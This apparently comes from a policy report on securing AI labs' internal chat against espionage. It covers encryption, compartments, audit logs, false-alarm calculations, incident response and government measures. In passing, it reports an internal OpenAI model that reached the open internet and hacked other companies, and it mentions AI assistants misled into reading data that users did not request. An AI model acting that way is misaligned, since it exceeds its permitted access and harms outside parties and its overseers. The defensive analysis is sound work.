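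Slack decided against end-to-end encryption when designing its key-management product, partly because some features would stop working. Teams offers it for calls and meetings but not for chat. Microsoft notes that it also disables server-side functions such as translation and data loss prevention, which scans for sensitive material leaving the company. A lab that wants its text encrypted this way has to use a product other than Slack or Teams, and can no longer scan messages on the server for stray passwords.

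The design suits small groups that will talk for a few days and won't need to search the conversation later, such as engineers repairing a serious flaw. It is less suitable for phones. RAND's level 4 forbids staff to share or store secrets through any mobile messaging app, even an end-to-end encrypted one. A spy who controls the phone can read the messages after the app decrypts them.

### Running a server or isolating a network

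A lab that runs its own chat server keeps its messages off the supplier's machines. But it must protect the server and install fixes itself, sometimes for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, as in the 2025 SharePoint attacks. Keeping one qualified person on duty at all times requires 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. The lab must also monitor its own administrators, who can often read everything on the server.

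A large chat supplier can afford far more security engineers than a lab running its own chat server, so a lab that copied its whole workspace to a server on the public internet might end up worse off. A small server makes more sense if it holds only the most sensitive discussions and staff can reach it only through the lab's private network. An attacker then has to get into that network before using a flaw in the chat software, and the lab has fewer apps and users to check.

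An isolated network goes further and has no internet connection. OpenAI reportedly keeps some internal systems offline unless someone approves a connection, mainly to protect its model weights. Researchers on an isolated network can't join a discussion from home, and software updates, papers and AI models have to come in through a controlled transfer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would confine the most sensitive work at level 5 to such networks in guarded buildings and forbid staff to discuss it anywhere else.

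Isolation still depends on people and on what they carry in. Situational Awareness lists the infiltration of an isolated atomic weapons programme among the operations states have carried out. A researcher can also remember a two-sentence secret and repeat it after work, whatever network it was on.

### Matching the design to the target

The right combination depends on whether the lab assumes that its chat supplier may be compromised. That assumption is reasonable at SL4, since a state-linked group used a stolen Microsoft key to get into hosted email. At SL3, where the expected attackers are criminals and disgruntled employees, a good hosted service with strict settings may be enough. The table extends RAND's benchmarks to the choice of chat platform, a step RAND doesn't take.

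| Target for secrets | Where to discuss them | Main settings | Who could still read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Standard hosted service | Passkeys, managed devices, few apps, sharing by need | An insider, or an intruder at the supplier |
| SL3 | Hosted service, preferably with customer-held keys | Formal compartments, three months' history, no personal devices, a separate assistant for each compartment | An intruder at the supplier, or an insider within one compartment |
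| SL4 | Small self-run server, reachable only from approved offices | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person approval, no phones, AI only on the lab's own servers | An insider within one compartment, or an intruder who gets through the private network |
| SL5 | Isolated network in a guarded building, with government help | Nobody belongs to two top compartments, no remote work | A recruited insider, or a state that gets into the building |

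Customer-held keys are optional at SL3 because they add little protection against a stolen login. If the budget is limited, compartments and managed devices should come first. At SL4, end-to-end encryption on managed laptops could add protection against an intruder on the lab's own server, if the team can do without central search.

Securing the chat platform alone can't bring a lab up to any of these levels. RAND's benchmarks also cover staff vetting, buildings, other software and the suppliers of all of these, and a secret protected in chat may also be stored in an ordinary code repository.

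Under the draft targets for different kinds of information, most employees could stay on the hosted service. Routine results, training schedules and chip capacity would remain there with SL3 settings. Breakthrough methods, unfixed flaws and collected research summaries would move to the small server, and the lab would have to stop assistants on the general platform from summarizing the same work again. SL5 takes the longest to prepare, and RAND expects its secure buildings and cleared staff to take years, so a lab that thinks it will need SL5 should begin planning while its secrets are still on the small server.

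## Detecting a compromise and responding to it

A lab's chance of noticing an intruder depends mostly on where the intruder reads its messages. An intruder using an employee's login leaves some entries in logs that the lab can search, but one with access to the chat supplier's servers may leave traces only on those servers.

| Intrusion | Possible signs | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen login or token | New device or network address, bulk downloads, odd searches | The lab, in its audit logs |
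| Connected app | New permissions, more requests than usual, unfamiliar addresses | The lab in part, and the app's maker |
| Misled AI assistant | Reading or searching that the user didn't ask for | The lab, if the platform logs what assistants read |
| Virus or exploit on a device | Unknown programs, copied login files | The lab, if it monitors the device |
| Supplier's servers | Unusual database reads, misuse of staff tools or keys | The supplier |
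| Recruited employee | Searches outside their own work, or nothing at all | The lab, unless the employee only reads and photographs |

### Why the lab may see nothing

When an employee downloads a file, the request passes through the part of the platform that checks permissions and records the event in the customer's log. An intruder who copies messages directly from the supplier's database bypasses that software, so the lab's log has no record of the copying.

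Ordinary reading of messages leaves few traces. Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions* lists the events that customers can look up, including exports, file downloads, new apps and views of a public channel by someone who hasn't joined it. The list has no entry for members reading messages in their own channels, or for Slack's staff reading them. According to CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025), Teams logs the reading of a message only when a program fetches it through Graph, Microsoft's interface for software.

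The State Department noticed the 2023 Exchange theft because Microsoft's mail service logged access to individual emails. According to CISA, Microsoft then searched the same type of record for unexpected application identifiers to find the other victims. A spy who forged a token for a chat platform and read messages through the normal app might leave no comparable record.

### What to demand from the supplier

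The lab has to get some of this evidence by contract. CISA says that technology suppliers should provide "high-quality audit logs to customers at no extra charge", but Slack offers audit logs only on its Enterprise plans. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency, advises organisations to monitor their suppliers' administrative work and watch for unexpected behaviour by cloud services. A lab could ask its chat supplier for:

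- **Logs of reading.** The lab should be able to copy them to its own storage continuously and keep them for at least a year. Microsoft's standard audit logs go back 180 days by default. If the lab discovered an intruder after 312 days, the average length of the zero-day attacks in the antivirus study, those logs would no longer cover the first 132 days.
- **Records of supplier staff access.** These should show who opened the lab's content, when and why. Slack already logs one action by its own staff, when a security agent resets a user's password.
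- **Early notice.** The supplier should phone named people at the lab within 24 hours of suspecting an intrusion, and correct its account as it learns more. An intruder might read a warning posted in the workspace.
- **Preserved evidence.** The supplier should keep its internal logs once either side suspects a break-in, and let an agreed outside investigator examine them.
- **Freedom to warn others.** The lab should be able to share technical details with other customers and the authorities.

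The one-year and 24-hour periods are suggestions, not official standards. A supplier may refuse to open internal logs that contain other customers' data. A lab with a few thousand users has limited bargaining power, but several labs on the same platform could ask together. Even under a good contract, a supplier can't warn a lab about an intruder it hasn't noticed, and an intruder who controls the supplier's servers may be able to alter the logs.

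### Alerts on bulk reading and unusual searches

Slack analyses activity for its Enterprise customers and adds alerts to their audit logs. Slack's *Anomalous events* describes alerts for excessive downloads, suspicious searching, tools that copy messages in bulk, and login cookies that don't match the expected device. Administrators can exempt trusted network addresses to reduce false alarms, but the exemption would also cover an intruder working through the lab's own private network.

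A user's search terms can reveal more than how much they read. CISA recommends looking for sensitive terms searched by people outside the relevant team, searches at odd hours, and the same phrase searched from several accounts within a short time. The last pattern could mean an intruder is working through a prepared list. CISA's examples come from email and SharePoint, but a lab could apply them to Slack, which lets authorised staff export search records for the past 90 days.

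CISA warns that flagging every new search term would produce many false alarms. Researchers constantly look up unfamiliar projects, and AI assistants may read hundreds of threads for legitimate reasons. Slack logs reads and searches by AI apps that connect through its server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking assistants to other software, so a lab can set separate limits for those apps.

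### A false-alarm calculation

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when intrusions are rare. Assume that:

- 3,000 people each use one account on 250 days a year, which makes 750,000 account-days
- the detector flags 0.1 percent of innocent account-days
- one intruder uses one stolen account on 20 days during the year
- the detector flags 30 percent of the days when the intruder is active

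Each year the lab gets about 750 false alarms, or 3 a day, and about 6 real ones. The detector is almost certain to flag the intruder at least once, but only 1 alarm in 126 is real. At half an hour each, the false alarms take up 375 hours a year, about a fifth of one analyst's time. The lab can manage this workload, but an analyst who has dismissed a hundred harmless alarms may dismiss a real one too. Ten such detectors would produce 30 false alarms a day, enough to occupy two analysts.

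The lab can reduce false alarms by investigating only when two detectors of this quality flag the same account on the same day. If the detectors are independent, it gets less than one false alarm a year and still has an 85 percent chance of catching the intruder. In practice they won't be independent, because a researcher travelling with a new laptop can set off both. If a tenth of one detector's false alarms coincide with the other's, the lab gets 75 false alarms a year.

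Slack's engineers advise against treating a single alert as an incident. In their example, unfamiliar software combined with excessive downloads suggests that someone is copying data in bulk. If the network address or login cookie has also changed, an outsider may have stolen an employee's session.

A patient intruder can avoid all of these alerts by reading at an employee's normal pace. If the detector flags the intruder no more often than anyone else, it has only a 2 percent chance of raising an alarm in 20 days. Losing five well-chosen messages would be enough to fail Dean's test for protecting secrets, and an intruder can read that many without downloading in bulk.

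### Reviewing connected apps

The lab can use the audit log to find apps that recently gained permissions and apps whose tokens stayed active after the person who installed them left. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign by SCATTERED SPIDER* recommends regular audits of connected applications.

An audit of what an app may read won't reveal a stolen token, because the thief has the same permissions as the app. The lab also needs to check each app's activity and the IP addresses it connects from. The known Salesforce thefts through Drift lasted about ten days, so a check every 30 days would have had only about a one in three chance of happening during them. Automatic alerts on new addresses would make the lab much less likely to miss a theft between checks.

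### Decoys and false details

A decoy is something nobody has an honest reason to use. The lab might post a document with an attractive title in a quiet channel and set an alert for anyone who opens it. A decoy credential looks like a working key, but it grants no access and alerts the lab when someone tries it. NIST lists such deception technology among the things an organisation should monitor.

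Decoy credentials have an advantage over activity alerts because the alarm is in the lab's own systems. If a spy copies messages from the supplier's database and later tries a key found in them, the lab can learn of a theft that left nothing in its chat logs. Decoys would work well against an intruder like the one in the Drift case, who searched the stolen data for credentials. But an intelligence service that only wants to read messages has no need to try keys, and an experienced one will suspect a trap.

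Staff and software can also trigger decoys by accident, such as when a curious employee opens a decoy document or an AI assistant summarises it. The lab's own scanner for leaked passwords may find a decoy key and delete it. To prevent this, the lab has to keep a list of decoys, which must stay out of chat.

The lab can also put slightly different false details in different channels, a technique called a canary trap. One channel might call an invented supplier Alder and another might call it Rowan. If a phishing email later mentions Rowan, the lab knows which channel to investigate. Six details with two versions each give 64 combinations, enough to mark each of the 40 compartments in the earlier example. If an outsider repeats only one detail, the lab can rule out only half the compartments.

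This method works only if the stolen detail reappears somewhere the lab can see it. It identifies which channel leaked, but not who was responsible or how they got in. An assistant may ruin the test by copying the detail into another channel, or a spy who reads both channels may notice the difference. The false details should be trivial, because an invented experimental result could mislead the lab's own researchers. False details should never appear in safety records or information for investors.

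### Before the intruder knows

Once the lab has good reason to suspect an intrusion, the response team should move to a separate channel. CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), a joint advisory that American and allied agencies updated in July 2025, describes a criminal group that often searches victims' Slack, Teams and email for discussion of its intrusion. The group also frequently joins the calls where defenders are planning the response.

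The separate channel needs its own accounts and clean devices, and it shouldn't use the lab's normal sign-in system. Team members should confirm one another's identities in person or on a known phone number. They should also keep chatting as usual on the main platform, because an intruder might notice if the whole security team went quiet. The lab has to set all this up before an incident, since sending invitations through compromised email would reveal the plan to the intruder.

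The team should next preserve evidence. It should copy the audit logs, search records and data from affected devices, and phone the supplier to ask it to keep its internal logs. It also needs to pause any automatic deletion that would destroy evidence, including the expiry of old messages in affected channels. NIST advises organisations to protect the integrity of this evidence, record where it came from, and limit who can see the investigation's notes.

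Collecting evidence can alert the intruder. Slack's audit logs record searches and exports of the logs themselves, so someone with a stolen administrator account might see that an investigation has begun. If the lab already copies its logs to separate storage every day, investigators can work from those copies instead.

### Expelling at once or watching first

Official guidance varies by case. In the FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), American and allied agencies advise defenders to learn the full extent of the intruders' access where possible, then remove all of it at once, because a partial response can alert the intruders while they still have another way in. Their advice mainly concerns telecommunications and other critical networks, where Chinese state-sponsored groups keep several methods of access.

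NIST tells organisations to weigh quick recovery against the value of observing the attacker. Some organisations move an intruder into a controlled environment to gather evidence, but NIST warns that deliberate delay can be dangerous because the intruder may gain more access or enter other systems. It recommends consulting the legal department first.

For a lab's chat, a simple calculation can help. Let *p* be the chance that immediate expulsion would miss a second way in, and *q* the chance of missing it after watching for *w* days. Let *D* be the number of days that a missed route would stay open. If each day of access does equal harm, watching is worthwhile when

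*w* < (*p* − *q*) × *D*.

Suppose the team suspects that a state has been inside for months, and puts *p* at 30 percent, *q* at 10 percent and *D* at 100 days. Watching for 5 days is then worthwhile, because it saves an expected 20 days of later access. For a single stolen login with no sign of anything else, *p* might be 5 percent and *q* 1 percent. Watching would then save only 4 days, less than the 5 days spent watching, so the lab should expel the intruder immediately. These numbers are invented. Each day of access does more harm if a team is about to post a breakthrough, so the lab should then expel the intruder sooner or move that discussion elsewhere.

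A lab may have made this choice in advance without realising it. Slack can automatically end a user's sessions after certain alerts, and does so by default for data scraping and access through Tor. Ending sessions is sensible protection against ordinary thieves, but it also lets a more capable intruder know that the lab has noticed something.

If the intruder is on the supplier's servers, the lab can't expel them. If the lab holds its own encryption keys, it can withdraw them, but this shuts down its chat. Alternatively, it can quietly move its most sensitive conversations to another platform while routine discussion continues on the compromised one.

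### Removing access and assuming the worst

The team should first isolate or replace infected devices, because a virus could steal the new credentials as soon as staff receive them. It should then revoke every affected access token at the same time. In Slack, an administrator can sign a user out of all devices from the audit log dashboard, but must deal with apps' tokens separately. The team must also look for accounts, apps and login devices that the intruder added. The criminals in CISA's advisory register their own second-factor devices after taking over an account, so they can keep logging in even after the password changes.

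The team next establishes what the intruder could read. If an account was stolen, the team lists every channel, file and connected service that the account could open during the intrusion, including anything its AI assistants could search. CISA notes that Microsoft's logs include a session number that can help separate the intruder's actions from the real employee's. If the supplier was breached, the list may have to cover the whole workspace. NIST warns that a superficial search for other affected systems could let the intrusion continue on those it misses.

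The lab should assume that the intruder read everything on the list. The platform doesn't log ordinary reading, so a thread with no record of being opened may still have been read. Staff should replace every password and token that appeared in those messages, prioritize fixing any flaws discussed there, and warn colleagues if the messages would help a foreign service deceive or recruit them.

The lab also has to tell others. NIST advises organisations to notify affected third parties as laws and contracts require, and to contact law enforcement according to criteria set in advance. Executives then wouldn't have to decide during a crisis whether an intruder was a private individual, as OpenAI's executives did in 2023. Other labs on the same platform may be victims too, so their security teams need the technical details quickly. The first warning should go through private contacts, because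 the FBI and its partners caution that a response on one network can prompt intruders to hide their access on others.

Finally, managers should revisit any plan that depended on secrecy. If a lab expected an unpublished method to give it a six-month lead and planned to spend three of those months on extra safety testing, it should now plan as if a rival has the method. It may still be right to finish the tests, but the lab can no longer count on staying ahead while it runs them.

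## What governments can do

A frontier lab can do most of what is needed to keep criminals out of its workplace chat. It also needs its own government's help against a foreign intelligence service, because the government may know who is attacking and has legal power over the chat supplier. By December 2026, the US government had acted mainly on how AI models could be misused, and others had proposed plans for protecting model weights. Very little of this covered the labs' internal conversations.

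| Instrument | Who has the power | What exists by December 2026 | What it could do for chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and briefings | FBI, NSA, CISA | Public alerts about particular tools and groups | Tell labs what to look for in their logs |
| Security tests | NSA, with the consent of the lab or supplier | Voluntary tests of models' hacking skills | Find a way into a workspace before a spy does |
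| Standards | US agencies, states, the EU | Laws and a voluntary accord, mostly about models | Set a common level of protection for secrets |
| Duties on suppliers | Congress, the EU, the UK | European rules on reporting flaws and incidents | Reveal break-ins that a lab can't see |
| Staff vetting | Labs, and the government for security clearances | The labs' own checks | Make a spy in a small group less likely |
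| Prosecution and sanctions | Justice Department, Treasury | One conviction for China, a new task force | Deter people whom the police can reach |

### Warnings and briefings

An agency that finds spies in one company can warn others. In December 2025, CISA, the NSA and their Canadian counterpart published an advisory on BRICKSTORM, malware that Chinese-linked spies had used against technology companies. The spies entered one victim's systems in April 2024 and stayed until at least 3 September 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers use back door for potential 'sabotage,' US and Canada say* (2025). The agencies also released an analysis of eight samples of the malware, so a lab could check its own machines. But a lab that kept logs for a year could have searched back only to December 2024, eight months after the spies entered that victim's systems.

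Public warnings omit details because intruders read them too. In a classified briefing, an agency could tell a lab that a particular foreign intelligence service is looking for flaws in the lab's chat platform. But only someone with a clearance could hear this, and they might not be allowed to tell the engineers why a setting has to change. A short unclassified list of network addresses and app names would often be more useful to the people who search the workspace's logs.

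The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants the FBI, NSA and CIA to work much more closely with labs and their IT suppliers on monitoring applications, separating information, and counterintelligence operations to "track and mislead" industrial spies. This part of its 2026 plan could apply directly to workplace chat, since chat suppliers are IT suppliers. Misleading spies through chat would be difficult, though, because the lab's own researchers might believe false results planted there.

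Top US officials' public warnings have been too general to give security teams anything to search for. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also heads the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in October 2026 to coordinate AI policy. He said that companies "need to be wary" of foreign espionage, according to Frudd's *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (2026). CISA, which would send many of the more specific warnings, has lost staff to job cuts and has had no Senate-confirmed head for nearly two years, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

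### Tests of labs and their suppliers

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

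The order aims, among other things, to protect American intellectual property from theft, but it does not require labs to secure their own systems. The government has not published the framework for early access. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) says that submitted models will reportedly stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and that the developer's own employees will have limited access. These rules would protect the model during the review, but the developers would presumably still discuss it in their usual chat workspace.

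An intelligence agency could test that workspace too, if the lab agreed. An NSA team might start with an ordinary employee's login and see whether it could reach a restricted training method, directly or through an AI assistant. The assessments that put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3 are a poor substitute for such a test. According to Khaleej Times, Anthropic says RAND made them without access to its systems. Cathedral and Hacktron, by contrast, showed weaknesses in the labs' business systems within days.

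Testing the supplier's servers is harder because they hold other customers' messages. The supplier could create two dummy workspaces and let the testers try to break into one from the other. That would test the separation between customers without exposing anyone's conversations. Slack sells a version of its product to US government agencies, so the government could ask for such tests as a customer, without a new law.

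### Security standards and frontier AI laws

IFP's most developed security proposal is for the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for protecting weights at SL4 or SL5. Defence and intelligence agencies would work with research centres such as RAND to agree on the guidelines and test them in a government data centre. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for work on such protection. IFP cites RAND's cost estimates of $37–50 million for a small proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version.

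The pilot would show whether the guidelines work before anyone imposes them on a lab. It would also give the government somewhere to move a dangerous model quickly. But the pilot would only run models, and researchers would still discuss how to train them elsewhere. The agencies could add a small isolated chat system and have one research team try it for a few months to learn how much the restrictions slow people down. RAND's 2026 benchmarks for algorithmic secrets could serve as the first draft of the rules.

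*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, August 2025) argued that the government should treat labs as strategic national assets, and noted that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while models improve within months. Supporters of lighter regulation reply that labs already have good commercial reasons to protect themselves. Those reasons are weaker for secrets that several labs share, since a careless competitor can still leak them. A common standard would address this, but supporters of a standard meant to keep out the most capable states would also have to answer the argument that letting rivals see something helps deterrence.

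California and New York have passed the main American laws on frontier labs. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must describe how they secure unreleased model weights. The law doesn't set a required level of security or specifically address internal messages. A lab that added a promise about chat could be penalized for breaking it, which is a reason not to add one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework.

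Both laws cover models that a lab uses only internally, but they require labs to report only a narrow set of incidents. According to IFP, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and hacked other companies. A spy who only read messages would be even less likely to trigger a report.

Several federal bills would add duties, though none was law when IFP wrote. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models, which probably wouldn't include the theft of chat messages. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025 might help more, because it would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities. It might cover an engineer whose warnings that too many people could read a sensitive channel had been ignored.

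On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies promise to stop their models from hacking others in unintended ways, but the published summary includes no promise to protect their own systems from hackers. The accord has no legal force, but its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could include minimum security requirements for workplace chat.

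The EU's AI Act goes further than the accord because it is binding. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Like the accord, the Act focuses on the model. A regulator that wanted to cover workplace conversations could ask each lab to name, in confidence, the strongest attacker it aims to stop, with separate answers for weights and secrets.

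### Duties on chat suppliers

A lab often can't see an intruder on its chat supplier's servers, so a legal duty on suppliers could protect the lab's messages more than most rules for labs would. The US has no general law requiring chat suppliers to give customers logs of who read their messages, and CISA's advice to supply free logs isn't binding.

Europe regulates suppliers more closely. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, makers of connected hardware and software must assess security risks throughout a product's life and ship it without known exploitable flaws, as Mondaq's *What Next-Gen AI Tools Mean For European And US Cybersecurity* explains. Since September 2026 they have also had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, starting with a warning within 24 hours. The EU's NIS2 directive gives cloud suppliers the same deadline for a first warning about significant incidents. British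 regulations from 2018 give cloud services 72 hours to notify the regulator.

Those reports go first to European or British authorities, and an American lab might not hear about them quickly. A law designed to counter espionage would give every customer the protections that a lab must otherwise negotiate, including prompt warnings, a year of access records and logs of what was read. It would also require the supplier to disclose serious flaws in its servers after fixing them, even if customers have no update to install.

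Publishing those flaws would fill a gap in the public record. Google's researchers found that suppliers of hosted services often fix flaws discovered by AI without requesting an entry in the public catalogue, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The researchers also counted an average of 11 zero-days a month in use during the first eight months of 2026, up from 8 in 2025. A lab can't tell how many more zero-days there were in hosted services.

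Logs of which messages employees read would be cheap to store. If 3,000 people each open 500 messages a day on 250 days a year, and each log entry takes 300 bytes, the lab produces about 112 GB of entries. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them all for a year costs less than $30. The main drawbacks are the engineering work and the loss of privacy. A manager could use a complete record of what each employee reads to find a critic, and a spy who stole it could learn which threads the best researchers follow. The law should therefore limit who may search these logs and for what purpose.

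### Vetting staff

The government grants security clearances for classified work, but most chat in a commercial lab isn't classified, so the government has no automatic role in checking who reads it. It could help by telling a lab about a candidate's known links to an intelligence service, or by offering clearances to the few people who handle the most valuable secrets.

Vetting works best together with compartmentation, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose ten of a lab's 2,000 researchers (0.5 percent) work for a foreign service, and a check catches half of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. The lab removes five spies and has to deal with about 40 innocent people. Five spies remain, so a foreign service can still read any channel open to all the researchers. In a compartment of 30 people, however, the chance of at least one spy falls from 14 percent to about 7 percent.

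Excluding people by nationality instead would remove many innocent researchers and could still miss spies. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 researchers are Chinese nationals and half of the spies are among them, an assumption that favors the policy. Excluding all 300 would also remove five spies, but the lab would lose 295 innocent researchers. Some would probably take what they know to a competitor, perhaps in China. The foreign intelligence service could then recruit people with other passports. The engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI is a Saudi national, so a rule aimed at Chinese citizens would not have applied to him.

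The best argument for nationality rules is that some governments can pressure their citizens through relatives at home, whatever the citizens themselves want. A lab that ignored this danger would leave those employees without help. The danger justifies asking about family pressure, offering a confidential way to report threats, and applying stricter checks to anyone entering a top compartment, but not nationality rules.

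US export law could also restrict access by nationality. It treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US as an export to that person's country, with exceptions such as permanent residents. If the Commerce Department placed export controls on certain training methods, a lab might need a licence before adding some of its own researchers to a channel where they were discussed. The rule would be very hard to apply to a fast-moving thread, where a routine question can lead to a description of a controlled method.

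### Prosecution and sanctions

The US can already prosecute people who steal trade secrets for a foreign government or break into computers. The conviction of the former Google employee shows that such a case can succeed. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to obtain trade secrets for a foreign power.

Executive Order 14409 gives priority to cases in which someone uses AI to break into a computer. A spy who logged in with a stolen password, without using AI, would still be breaking the law, but the case would not get that priority. On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its remit is broad enough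 to include the theft of a lab's messages.

Prosecution deters employees more than hackers, because an employee in San Francisco is easier to arrest than an intelligence officer in China. Prosecution also depends on evidence. If the platform doesn't log what users read, prosecutors may be able to prove that someone logged in but not which secrets they took.

The US can sanction foreign companies that work for an intelligence service, cutting them off from American banks and customers. In January 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company over its role in Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into telecommunications networks. In November 2026, Microsoft named Salt Typhoon among the users of Artex, an AI hacking tool, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool*. The sanctions may have made the group's work more expensive but didn't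 stop it.

An agreement not to spy on AI labs looks unlikely. Trump told Fox News before meeting Xi Jinping in November that "we spy on China; they spy on us," and that he thought the US did it better. IFP also wants American agencies to spy more on Chinese labs, including their executives, research leaders and IT systems.

### When the government finds the flaw first

The NSA protects American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. If it finds an unknown flaw in a chat platform, it can protect every customer by telling the supplier, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. China requires companies to report flaws to the state, which creates a similar temptation to exploit them, on a larger scale.

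The US decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The government set it up in a 2010 document, which the public learned about only in 2014, and replaced it with a published charter in November 2017, according to Ambastha. Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017), in *It’s Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities*, describe the choice as one between notifying the supplier and temporarily using the flaw. Under the charter, the process works roughly like this:

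1. An agency that finds an unknown flaw sends it to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies on a review board. They include the CIA and FBI, and civilian departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security.
3. If the agencies disagree, the board weighs how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, what damage they could do, and what the flaw is worth for spying. It votes if it can't reach a consensus.
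4. If the board decides to disclose, an agency normally tells the supplier within seven business days. If the board decides to keep the flaw, it reviews that decision every year.

Agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can restrict disclosure, so an agency that bought an exploit may be unable to report the underlying flaw. The labs have no seat on the board that reviews such flaws and would not know if it were discussing one in their chat platform. Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* calls for more transparency and accountability, and Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* calls for a law that makes disclosure the default.

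The US government sometimes discloses valuable flaws. In 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a severe flaw in Windows, as OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* recounts. But the government has also lost control of flaws it kept secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that exploited security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet that many American companies used. Healey, in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, asks whether the NSA should have told the suppliers beforehand.

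There is a serious case for not disclosing a flaw in a chat platform that American labs use. Foreign companies and officials use the same platform, and a government could exploit the flaw to read their messages. Those messages might reveal an attack, a weapons sale, or even a foreign service's plan to steal from the labs. Fixing the flaw also wouldn't keep out a rival that had another one.

The case for disclosing a flaw is stronger when it is on an American supplier's servers. The US can often order the supplier to hand over a foreign target's messages, so it has less need to break in. A legal order reveals the target to the supplier, but the government can accept that more easily than the loss of several labs' secrets. The US would also learn little about the most important Chinese labs by exploiting the flaw, because Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all sell their own workplace chat software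 and presumably use it.

Disclosing a flaw in a server the supplier runs also has few side effects, because the supplier can fix it before publishing any details. With an app or a customer-run server, the published fix can help attackers. A security researcher recently used a language model to turn one published fix into a working exploit in 30 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

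The trade-off can be put as a simple inequality. Let *V* be what a year of spying with the flaw is worth to the government. Let *L* be the damage a rival could do with the same flaw that a fix would prevent, and *p* the chance that the rival already has it or finds it during the year. Keeping the flaw is worthwhile only if

*V* > *p* × *L*.

If *p* is 5.7 percent, the yearly rate of public rediscovery in Ablon and Bogart's data, the government should keep the flaw secret unless the possible damage is more than about 17 times the value of the spying. At 30 percent, the limit falls to about three times. A capable rival's chance of finding the flaw today could well be higher than 5.7 percent, because that figure leaves out secret discoveries and predates AI tools. The Decoder reports that a researcher who found a flaw in an online shop in April 2026 was the eleventh person to report it in six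 weeks.

If a server flaw opens several labs' workspaces at once, *L* is very large and the government should almost always disclose it. Disclosure may not be the right choice for a flaw in customer-run software used mostly by foreign targets. The government could also keep a flaw secret while quietly advising the labs to move their most sensitive discussions. But all the other customers would stay exposed, and a rival who noticed several labs moving suddenly could work out where to look.

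AI is also straining the process the US uses to decide which software flaws to keep secret. *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that this process must change to handle the coming flood of AI-discovered flaws. A board that reviews flaws one by one can't keep up if agencies find thousands.

Executive Order 14409 set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, that collects and checks software flaws found with AI. Gold Eagle passes them to suppliers through a platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. A CISA official says in MeriTalk's *CISA Official* that the clearinghouse is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that outside experts think the government has promised too much, but they also think Gold Eagle could help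 organisations decide what to fix first.

The order gives the NSA a role in forming the clearinghouse, which brings back the conflict of interest. A company that finds a flaw in a chat platform might reasonably wonder whether the NSA's hackers will see its report before the supplier does, and because reporting is voluntary, it can choose not to report. The government could remove much of this doubt by publishing a rule that every report goes to the supplier immediately and that no agency may use it for spying in the meantime.

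### When the protector is a risk

Government systems are also vulnerable to espionage. On 4 December 2026 The New York Times reported that US officials had grown "more confident" that China-linked hackers were behind break-ins at several agencies. According to IANS, the breaches affected an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, and the Agriculture Department. The hackers used Artex, a tool originally meant for defence that a Chinese engineer had released that summer. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation as disinformation.

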